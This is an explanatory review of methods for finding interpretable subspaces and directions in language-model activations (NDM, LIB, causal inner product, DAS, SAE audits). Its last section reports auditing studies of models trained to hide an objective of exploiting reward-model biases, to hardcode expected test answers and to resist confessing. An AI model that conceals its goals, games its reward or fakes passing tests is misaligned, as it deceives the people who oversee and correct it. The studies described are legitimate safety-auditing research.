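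### How neighbour distance minimization works

Huang and Hahn (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They assume that many features come in groups whose members exclude each other. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under". A network can store features in the same group along overlapping directions because they never interfere with each other. Features from different groups often occur together, so the network does better to keep the groups perpendicular.

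In this account, each group has its own subspace, and superposition happens inside it. The subspace acts like a program variable, such as "previous token", and the features are its possible values. Engels and colleagues would count dog breeds as separate features, but Huang and Hahn would look for one subspace that holds them all.

#### A three-dimensional example

Huang and Hahn illustrate the method with two groups of features in three dimensions. Three features lie in the x-y plane, and two lie along the z axis. Suppose the first three point in directions 120 degrees apart, one of them along x, and the other two point up and down. Each activation contains one feature from each group, with a strength from 0 to 1.

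The correct division is the x-y plane and the z axis. In the plane, every activation falls on one of three lines, so the points are crowded together. If you pair x with z instead, the points spread over a whole area and are further apart. With 10,000 activations, the average distances to the nearest other point are roughly:

| Division | Distance in the plane | Distance along the remaining axis | Total |
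|---|---|---|---|
| x-y and z | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 0.00025 |
| x-z and y | 0.0082 | 0.0001 | 0.0083 |

The wrong division gives a total about 33 times as large. Correlation couldn't have revealed this difference, because x, y and z are all uncorrelated with each other. PCA therefore gives no basis for grouping x with y rather than with z.

#### The training procedure

NDM learns a rotation R that makes these distances as small as possible:

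1. Rotate the activations and divide the coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. For each activation and each block, find the nearest other activation, using only the coordinates in that block.
3. Adjust R to reduce the average of these distances, while keeping it a rotation.
4. Every few thousand steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions.
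5. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, and continue training until no pair exceeds it.

Huang and Hahn began by dividing the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small into 24 blocks of 32. Their best settings produced between 11 and 13 subspaces, depending on the layer.

#### The link to total correlation

Total correlation extends mutual information to more than two quantities. For a set of subspaces, it is

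total correlation = sum of the entropies of the subspaces − entropy of the whole activation

A rotation leaves the last term unchanged, as in Akyol and Rose's argument about coding, so NDM only has to lower the entropies of the subspaces. Points that lie closer together have lower entropy, so NDM can use distances. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005) had already used this relationship for ISA in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*.

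The link is only approximate in NDM, because entropy depends on the logarithm of the distances, while NDM minimises the distances themselves. Huang and Hahn report that adding the logarithm didn't help in early tests.

NDM also differs from ISA in that it doesn't whiten the activations. This avoids amplifying noise but prevents NDM from separating groups whose subspaces aren't perpendicular.

### A test with known groups

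Huang and Hahn first trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and rebuild them. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group had no active feature on 25% of inputs and exactly one on the rest. The network left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained. It stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and the features within each group had overlapping directions.

NDM began with six blocks of two dimensions and merged them into two blocks of six dimensions. Each final block contained almost entirely one group, even though NDM used only the activations, not the list of features.

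In another network, with four groups, the evidence for which blocks to merge was clear. Two pairs of blocks had scaled mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. In larger networks, with 160 or 400 features, the rotation sometimes got stuck before it had fully separated the groups, and the final division was close but imperfect.

The perpendicular arrangement depended on how often the groups were active. When a group had no active features on 75% of inputs, features from different groups began to overlap, since they rarely occurred together. NDM is therefore probably better suited to variables that always have a value, such as the previous token, than to the rare behaviours an auditor may be looking for.

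### Five tests on GPT-2 Small

For a real language model, nobody has a list of the correct subspaces. Huang and Hahn instead used two tasks for which other researchers had already traced how GPT-2 Small gets its answer:

- **Names:** the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It does this partly by recording which name appears twice and where that name first appeared.
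- **Years:** after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives higher probability to endings above 32.

The researchers tested whether each piece of information lies in one subspace by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. For the years task, the first run used a sentence with 1732, and the second used the same sentence with 1701. They copied one subspace's coordinates from the second run into the first, measured how much the probability of valid years fell, and repeated this for every subspace.

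One 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability by 30 percentage points. None of the other 12 lowered it by more than 5.4 points, so the starting year was mostly represented in that subspace.

#### What the score measures

Huang and Hahn summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if patching every subspace has the same effect. With 13 subspaces, it is 0.92 if one of them has the entire effect. After looking at examples, they considered a score above 0.6 satisfactory.

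A subspace could also have a large effect just because it has many dimensions or contains most of the variance. The researchers therefore calculated the coefficient three times: for the raw effects, for the effects per dimension and for the effects per unit of variance. The average of the three for each test was:

| Information | NDM | Groups of SAE latents | PCA, high-variance axes in small subspaces | PCA, high-variance axes in large subspaces | Random rotation |
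|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| The repeated name | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Starting year | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| **Average** | **0.71** | **0.56** | **0.38** | **0.32** | **0.21** |

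The network's original axes also averaged 0.21, no better than a random rotation.

The second column shows what Huang and Hahn call the "Feature" baseline, which adapts the method that found the circles. It first groups SAE latents with similar directions. For each group, it finds the main directions in the activations that the group reconstructs, and these directions form one subspace. It then removes those directions and moves on to the next group, until it has divided the whole space.

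#### How strong the evidence is

NDM had the highest average in all five tests, but its lead over the SAE groups was very small in one of them. Its overall score of 0.71 is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same tests. The SAE groups' score of 0.56 benefited from similar selection, as it was the best of 13 results. Even NDM's worst setting scored 0.52, well above both versions of PCA.

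When the researchers trained NDM on activations from a different collection of web text, the best score in their comparison fell to 0.61, only slightly above the SAE groups.

In the PCA comparison, the researchers grouped principal components strictly in order of variance, using the subspace sizes that NDM had found. Grouping them by their remaining dependence might have worked better, so the result doesn't show that principal components are useless for this purpose. The study also doesn't test ICA followed by grouping, which would be an even more demanding comparison given its record in ISA.

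### Tests on larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to two models with roughly two billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They could not repeat the earlier tests because nobody had traced these models' processing in enough detail, so they created a conflict between a fact learned in training and a statement in the prompt. In one prompt, they first stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asked which prize he won. The model could get "Physics" only from its training and "Literature" only from the prompt.

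They made two altered versions of each prompt for patching:

- Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name makes the model's memory useless, but it can still copy from the text.
- Replacing only the first mention leaves the memory usable, but the text no longer says anything about Planck.

Qwen gave the answer from the text for about 60% of the unaltered prompts. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace in one layer using the first alteration raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace using the second alteration did not change how often the model answered from memory. This subspace therefore seems to matter only for memory. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered only for copying from the text. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected one of the two routes.

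With PCA, a random rotation or the original axes, subspaces that had a large effect under one alteration tended to have a large effect under the other too. This is good evidence that NDM separates the two routes better, but it doesn't show what the subspaces contain. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace could affect the use of memory by carrying some other signal, such as the person's name.

### What the subspaces contain

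To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn took one activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that subspace. They then read the matching texts to see what they had in common. At the word "a" in a text about software licences, four subspaces in layer 4 gave four different kinds of match:

| What the matching texts shared | Probable variable |
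|---|---|
| The current token was "a" | Current token |
| The token before it was "under" | Previous token |
| The token was at about position 118 | Position in the text |
| The text was about licences or permission | Topic |

These roles mostly stayed the same for other inputs, so an auditor could interpret a whole subspace from a few examples instead of labelling thousands of separate latents.

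But a subspace is harder to label than an axis. A label for an axis describes what makes the reading high or low, while a label for a subspace has to name a variable and explain where its values lie. You could test the label "previous token" by checking that the point in the subspace moves when that token changes and stays still when anything else changes. You would still need a separate description of where "under" lies to recognise that the previous token was "under".

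Some subspaces don't have one consistent role. One in layer 4 recorded whether an uncommon token had appeared before, and otherwise recorded the current token. Huang and Hahn suspect that NDM mixed two subspaces. They found no clear meaning for 2 of the 11 subspaces in layer 4 or for 4 of the 13 in layer 9. One of these unclear types of subspace mattered a great deal in a later layer, where it carried the position of the repeated name.

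### Where this approach falls short

The divisions are coarse. Five of the subspaces in layer 4, which together contain two-thirds of the layer's dimensions, encode slightly different aspects of the last few words. NDM also started with blocks of 32 dimensions and could only make them larger. The plane that contains the circle of days would therefore lie inside a much bigger subspace, and finding it would require another method.

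Merging can also join things an auditor wants to keep apart. A city's country almost determines its continent, so the two share a lot of information. Huang and Hahn expect that NDM might therefore merge them, which is partly why they chose a different kind of test for the larger models.

The method also assumes that the meaningful subspaces are perpendicular. If a network stores "engineer" and "man" along directions that aren't perpendicular, no rotation can put each one entirely in its own subspace. Whitening first, as ISA does, could separate them, but it would change the angle between them, so that angle would no longer measure how closely the network had associated the two.

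NDM also uses the same division for every input. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes splitting the space of activations into regions, each with its own small subspace, and describing an activation by its region and its position within that region. This may suit concepts that vary differently across contexts, but the auditor would have to interpret many local sets of axes instead of one.

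## Do the separated directions match what the network computes with?

The separated directions don't reliably match what the network computes with. PCA, ICA and SAEs describe how activations vary, but a network may ignore much of that variation. Researchers have tried to correct for this by measuring how sensitive later layers are to each direction, and by changing activations to see how the output changes. On language models, one attempt to build sensitivity into the axes made them no easier to interpret than PCA's. Changing activations gives stronger evidence, although a change can sometimes affect the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

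### Variation that the network ignores

Suppose a network receives a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs |x|, its size without the sign. It can do this with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = h₁ + h₂

If all values of x are equally common, the two units have the same variance and a correlation of −0.6. PCA therefore returns their difference, which equals x, and their sum, which equals |x| (up to scale). The difference accounts for 80% of the variance, so an auditor would probably look at it first. Labelling it "value of x" would be accurate, but moving the activation along this axis doesn't change the output.

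If the output weights change from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the network outputs x instead of |x|, and the axis that had no effect on the output becomes the only one that affects it. The hidden activations stay the same, so PCA, ICA, an SAE or any other method that uses only these activations cannot tell the two networks apart.

Some interpretability researchers expect the same problem in large models. Activations can preserve statistical patterns from the text that no later layer uses. A model also computes many things at once, and each computation can leave by-products that look meaningful, as the difference did here.

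A sparse method can also divide information differently from the network. Suppose later layers use colour and shape separately, and the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. An SAE with four latents would learn one for each combination, such as "red square", because each input then activates one latent instead of two.

Other researchers think these problems are less serious, because a latent for red squares still shows that the network represents colour and shape, and you can work out the effect of "red" by combining the effects of red squares and red circles. You can also test whether a feature matters by changing it. The critics answer that the neuron axes contain the same information, and that the purpose of a new basis is to show which combinations the network uses.

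The critics accept that sparsity sometimes favours the separate features. If three features from each of two groups are active together, representing their combinations takes nine active latents, while representing the features separately takes six. But which option is sparser depends on the data, so sparsity can't show which division the network uses.

### The Local Interaction Basis

In the |x| example, the gradient of the output shows which axis matters. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each hidden unit changed slightly, and here it is (1, 1) for every input. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used gradients in this way to choose axes for whole networks. Their method, LIB, has four steps:

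1. Apply PCA whitening to the activations at each chosen layer, dropping directions with almost no variance.
2. Start near the output and work backwards. At each layer, compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every direction in this one, for many inputs.
3. Rotate the white axes to line up with the main directions of these gradients.
4. Drop the axes that hardly affect the next layer, and scale the others by how much they affect it.

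Unlike ICA, LIB bases the rotation after whitening on what the next layer responds to. In the |x| network, LIB would drop the difference and keep the sum.

#### Results on small networks

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a clear axis should follow one frequency. LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. In the middle layer, about 14 of PCA's axes across the five networks appeared irrelevant, compared with 3 of LIB's. But LIB's axes were no clearer. Among the leading axes, more of LIB's than PCA's followed a single frequency in only one network, and slightly fewer did in another.

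LIB did better on five simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In every layer, it needed fewer connections between axes than PCA to preserve accuracy. It also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several axes.

To check their label for this direction, the researchers replaced each image's value along it with the average for the image's true category, animal or vehicle. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This gain is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

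#### Results on language models

In GPT-2 Small, the first four LIB directions that the researchers examined tracked a token's position in the text. The researchers could not make much sense of the others, and PCA gave very similar results. The strongest examples for one direction were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain the examples with middling values.

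LIB's axes were also supposed to have fewer connections between layers. With either LIB or PCA, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections before the model's prediction loss rose by 0.1. LIB allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB in this form doesn't work for large language models. They suspect the models have more features than dimensions, in which case no basis can separate them all. Another possible reason is that step 3 is essentially PCA on gradients. Its axes must be perpendicular, and it can mix two features that affect the next layer in related ways, just as PCA on activations can mix features that occur together.

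### Reading a feature and changing it

Even when you know that a network uses a feature, you may need one direction to read it and another to change it. Suppose a network stores features A and B along directions 60 degrees apart:

w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.5, 0.87)

The activation is a·w_A + b·w_B, where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Projecting it onto w_A gives a + 0.5b, which includes half of B. Reading A alone requires a direction perpendicular to w_B, which is r_A = (1, −0.58). Similarly, r_B = (0, 1.15) is perpendicular to w_A and reads B alone.

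To change A alone, however, you have to add w_A:

| Direction | Reading obtained by projection | Effect of adding it to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| w_A = (1, 0) | a + 0.5b | A rises by 1, B stays the same |
| r_A = (1, −0.58) | a | A rises by 1.33, B falls by 0.67 |

So the best direction for monitoring A would be a poor choice for steering it, because steering along that direction would also suppress B. The best directions for monitoring and steering are the same only if A and B are stored at right angles. A rotation uses the same axis to read and write a feature, so it is unsuitable when features overlap. ICA and SAEs can use different directions for reading and writing.

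If there are more features than dimensions, a direction that reads one feature perfectly may not exist. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, no direction is perpendicular to two of them.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found a way to calculate writing directions from reading directions at the last step of a language model. The model has an output vector g for every token in its vocabulary. If h is the final activation, the log of the odds of "queen" against "king" is

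h · (g_queen − g_king)

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore a reading direction for gender.

The ordinary angle between two such directions doesn't mean much. If you multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix and every final activation by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, the predictions stay the same but the angles can change. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular.

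They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The same matrix converts directions:

writing direction = C⁻¹ × reading direction

It works exactly in the example above. If A and B vary independently with variance 1 across the vocabulary, C⁻¹ has the rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75). Multiplying r_A by C⁻¹ gives (1, 0), which is w_A.

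The causal inner product is a form of whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) points out that multiplying the output vectors by C^(-1/2) and then measuring angles in the ordinary way gives the same result. But C comes from the model's weights, so correlations in a particular text collection don't affect it. If the French texts in a collection were mostly about men, a classifier trained on that collection could confuse French with male, but the correlation wouldn't affect directions calculated from word pairs.

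#### How well it works

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in a shared direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new measure, except for related ones such as verb forms.

Near-perpendicular directions are, by themselves, weak evidence that a network computes with them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such directions appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. LLaMA-2's output vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016.

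The steering results are more convincing. After "Long live the", adding the writing direction for gender made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In similar contexts, adding this direction raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king".

There is also some evidence that whitening helps to find features in the output vectors. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on these vectors found no meaningful features without whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) offers a possible reason. In all 17 models it tested, concept directions tended to avoid the directions along which the output vectors vary most. However, adding whitening to a method for transferring concept directions between languages gave no measurable benefit.

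The theory covers only the final activation and the output vectors, and it requires one freely varying concept for each dimension. An auditor examining a middle layer needs another method.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can examine a middle layer, but it needs a hypothesis about what the network computes. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, then look for a rotation that gives each variable its own axes.

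Their simplest example is a network that computes "P and Q". Each of its two inputs is 1 for true or 0 for false, and its hidden layer rotates them by 20 degrees to give the activations h₁ and h₂. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive value means true. The hypothesis is that the hidden layer stores P and Q separately.

We can test the hypothesis by copying the value of P from an input where P and Q are both true into an input where only Q is true. If the hypothesis is right, the output should become true.

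- **In the original axes:** the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94). Copying h₁ from the other input gives (0.60, 0.94), and the output is −0.26, which means false.
- **In the rotated axes:** undoing the 20-degree rotation gives (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which means true.

The hypothesis was right, but this wasn't visible in the original axes. In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until copying the chosen coordinates changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of copies that give the predicted output.

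DAS scored 100% on two tasks. In the first, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. In the second, a language model predicted whether one sentence implied another that differed from it by a single word.

Even a perfect score left some doubt about what the axes meant. The hypothesis for the sentences was that the model stores whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that the axes could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the model had stored the information needed to work out the relation, but apparently not the relation itself.

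DAS doesn't use correlation, and the axes it finds may have low variance. Its main limitation for auditing is that someone has to suspect the right variable beforehand, whereas methods such as NDM can propose subspaces without a hypothesis.

### Can a successful intervention be misleading?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can find a direction that changes the output even though the network doesn't normally use it. They call this an interpretability illusion. It needs two ingredients:

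- a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output;
- a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value for both inputs.

Suppose the disconnected direction is the horizontal axis and the dormant direction is the vertical axis. The activation is (1, 0) for the first input and (−1, 0) for the second. The output depends only on the vertical coordinate, which is normally 0 for both inputs.

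Patching the second activation along the diagonal to match the first activation's position on it gives (0, 1). The upward coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes too. This effect came from the dormant direction, although the difference between the inputs came from the disconnected one.

LIB would drop both directions, because one has no effect on later layers and the other has no variance. DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted output, so it can find the diagonal.

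Makelov and colleagues expect such cases to be common inside feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 hidden values and then reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. In the task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, DAS found a direction in one of these blocks that seemed to encode the order of the names. Earlier research had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task.

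They also found a direction for the same information that passed further checks of its role in the model. They recommend looking in the residual stream, where they consider the illusion less likely.

#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this can happen but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that faithfully describes the computation may include some of that variation.

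They also object to the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, patches along the rest, and counts the direction as illusory if most of the effect disappears. Their counterexample is a network with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching the third unit, which carries the signal, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

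This result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If you rescale it to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the output returns to 5 and the correct direction passes. They write that rescaling would make the drop larger, but here it removes the drop. A direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory also passes the rescaled test, so neither version separates good directions from bad ones in this network. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions can affect the output instead of one.

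The reply's criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. In the feed-forward blocks, patching produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and mention scores of around 85% in their own work on Alpaca, another language model. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the shift in the model's preference between the two names, and this shift can be large even if the preferred name stays the same.

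The two groups seem to disagree less about the mathematics than about what to call it. The version published in 2024 even lists Geiger, the lead author of DAS, as a co-author. The lesson for an auditor is to check whether a direction varies in ordinary use and whether the part that varies affects the output.

### When an SAE finds the right direction but the latent never fires

SAE latents raise a similar problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit, tested whether latents that point in the right direction also have the right effect.

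The audit used a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 numbers. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other 10. The audit trained two SAEs on the network's activations, each with 128 latents, one with 4 latents active at a time and the other with 13. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and the closest latent's was at least 0.90. The audit then deleted that latent when the feature was present, switched it on when the feature was absent, and measured the network's output each time.

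In a rerun with fixed settings, the better SAE recovered all 22 features, but for 2 of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. The other SAE recovered 18, and 3 of those had the same problem. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 77% of recovered features, but that is 17 of all 22 closest matches in the first run, whether or not they passed the 0.90 threshold. The paper identifies only one of those 17 as having passed.

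All five failures in the rerun have the same cause. The network stored two features in opposite directions along one line, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE learned one latent for the line, and a latent can only fire in the positive direction. The feature at the other end therefore never activated the latent, even though their directions matched almost perfectly except for sign, with a cosine between −0.986 and −0.9998 in the five cases.

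Such a latent was already at zero, so it was useless for monitoring the feature, and deleting it had no effect. Pushing it to a negative value, however, raised the feature's output at least 143 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average, which made the direction excellent for steering.

Part of the problem is that the scoring rule accepts matches with the wrong sign. If it didn't, none of these five features would have counted as recovered. But the audit also shows that comparing directions is not enough, because the dictionary direction determines only what a latent writes.

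The audit also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative example texts each. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a match, and for one of them the latent never fired. With so few cases, the true rate of matched latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so a closest match may be weak evidence of what a latent represents.

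### What intervention adds to a decorrelated basis

The two networks at the start of this section have identical activations, but an intervention can distinguish them. Moving the activation along h₁ − h₂ changes the output of only one network. PCA, whitening or ICA can yield this axis as a candidate, but determining whether it affects the output requires information about the later computation.

The intervention also has to match the intended use. If an auditor wants to monitor a feature, its reading should change when the concept appears, and removing the feature should change the model's behaviour. If the auditor wants to steer with it, adding its writing direction should produce the intended behaviour and little else. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other, as the five opposite pairs show. Both tests should also measure the model's own output, which targeted probe perturbation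 (TPP) doesn't do.

A failed edit is more informative if we know whether a better set of features could have succeeded. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a benchmark for how much an ideal set of features could achieve on the names task. For each name and each word order, they averaged the activations at chosen places in GPT-2 and subtracted the overall average. Swapping one of the resulting vectors for another let them change, for example, which name the model should give. Some SAEs trained only on sentences from this task allowed edits that were about as effective.

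But building the benchmark required knowing which properties of the sentence mattered, and measuring the effect of the edits required knowing which names to compare. An auditor looking for a hidden fault knows neither in advance, so it is easier to use an intervention to confirm a suspicion than to form one.

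## Do rotated bases help an auditor find a fault in a model?

There is no direct evidence yet that rotated bases help an auditor find a fault. The auditing studies below gave investigators SAEs, tools that turn activations into text, and several ways of prompting a model, but none tested a basis from PCA, whitening or ICA. Of the tools tested, SAEs are the closest to a rotated basis, and they helped in a few cases but made little difference in most. The best indirect evidence for PCA comes from a study of the characters a language model can play, in which the first principal component tracked a change linked to harmful answers.

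### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, by exploiting its mistakes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model came to have this motive. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find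 the motive behind all of these behaviours, so noticing only one, such as the preference for chocolate, is not enough.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. But people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents in 2025, which let them compare tools over many runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fake paper, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The researchers worry that the first SAE was mainly an elaborate way of searching the training data.

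The same problem could affect ICA. ICA Lens fits its axes to a general collection of text, and if the hidden motive barely affects the activations on that text, ICA has little signal from which to find it. Refitting ICA to more relevant text would take little compute, but the auditor would first need some idea of which text is relevant.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't use axes at all. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

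‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. This loss alone doesn't require readable text. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and then penalised the first copy for moving too far from that starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the auditing game with an NLA and an SAE, both trained only on general text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA found the motive in 12–15% of runs without seeing the model's training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for single symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

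The NLA had an advantage in this test because it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held knowledge of the fake paper. This is fair, since a company auditing its own model could do the same, but it helps explain why the NLA could name the motive. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. Agents that could search only the first-stage training data did well without an NLA, often by searching for "reward model" and finding the documents almost at once.

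NLAs have also helped explain a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

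However, an auditor can't take the texts literally. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that didn't contain it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks apply only to claims about the input, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

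### What the benchmarks found for SAEs

Among the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench*, SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with one model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific legislation. The AI investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government.

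Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two tools that only vary the prompts did so in 15.

In another case, the model wrote code that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE provided good evidence, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator didn't use it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. ICA components could easily lead to the same failure, since they also give an investigator clues but no hypothesis.

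The benefit of tools that read or change activations also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model. For models that learned their behaviour from documents and were given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, the tools did 3.5 percentage points worse than ordinary chat. So a good result for ICA on one kind of planted fault wouldn't show that it works on others.

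#### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find in activations, because narrow training can leave clear traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected odd behaviour that arose naturally. For example, they gave Gemma-3-27B a script with a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

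They then tested whether tools help an AI agent predict such results. The agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. It could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions, and this held for agents from three companies.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour came with an NLA text stating that the concept caused it. A list of active ICA components wouldn't include that causal claim either.

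The tools had less opportunity to help in this test than they would in a normal audit. The agent already had the whole conversation and a specific edit to judge, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent intervene on activations. The result doesn't rule out that activations could help an auditor notice a behaviour in the first place.

### The Assistant Axis

The best case for a single dominant axis comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They wanted to know how language models represent the characters they can play, including the helpful assistant that users normally meet. For each of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, they:

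1. asked the model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and to answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role;
2. used another model to remove answers that didn't fit the role;
3. averaged the activations over the remaining answers, to get one or two vectors per role;
4. subtracted the mean of these vectors and applied PCA.

Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the roles. The first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's normal assistant character lay almost at one end of this component, but nearer the middle of the others. The order of roles along the first component was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

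The later components were harder to name and less consistent across models. The third had a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, but almost none between either of them and Gemma.

#### The link to harmful answers

To test whether this axis matters for safety, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. But distance alone doesn't determine the outcome, because the roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, and "demon" led to more harmful answers.

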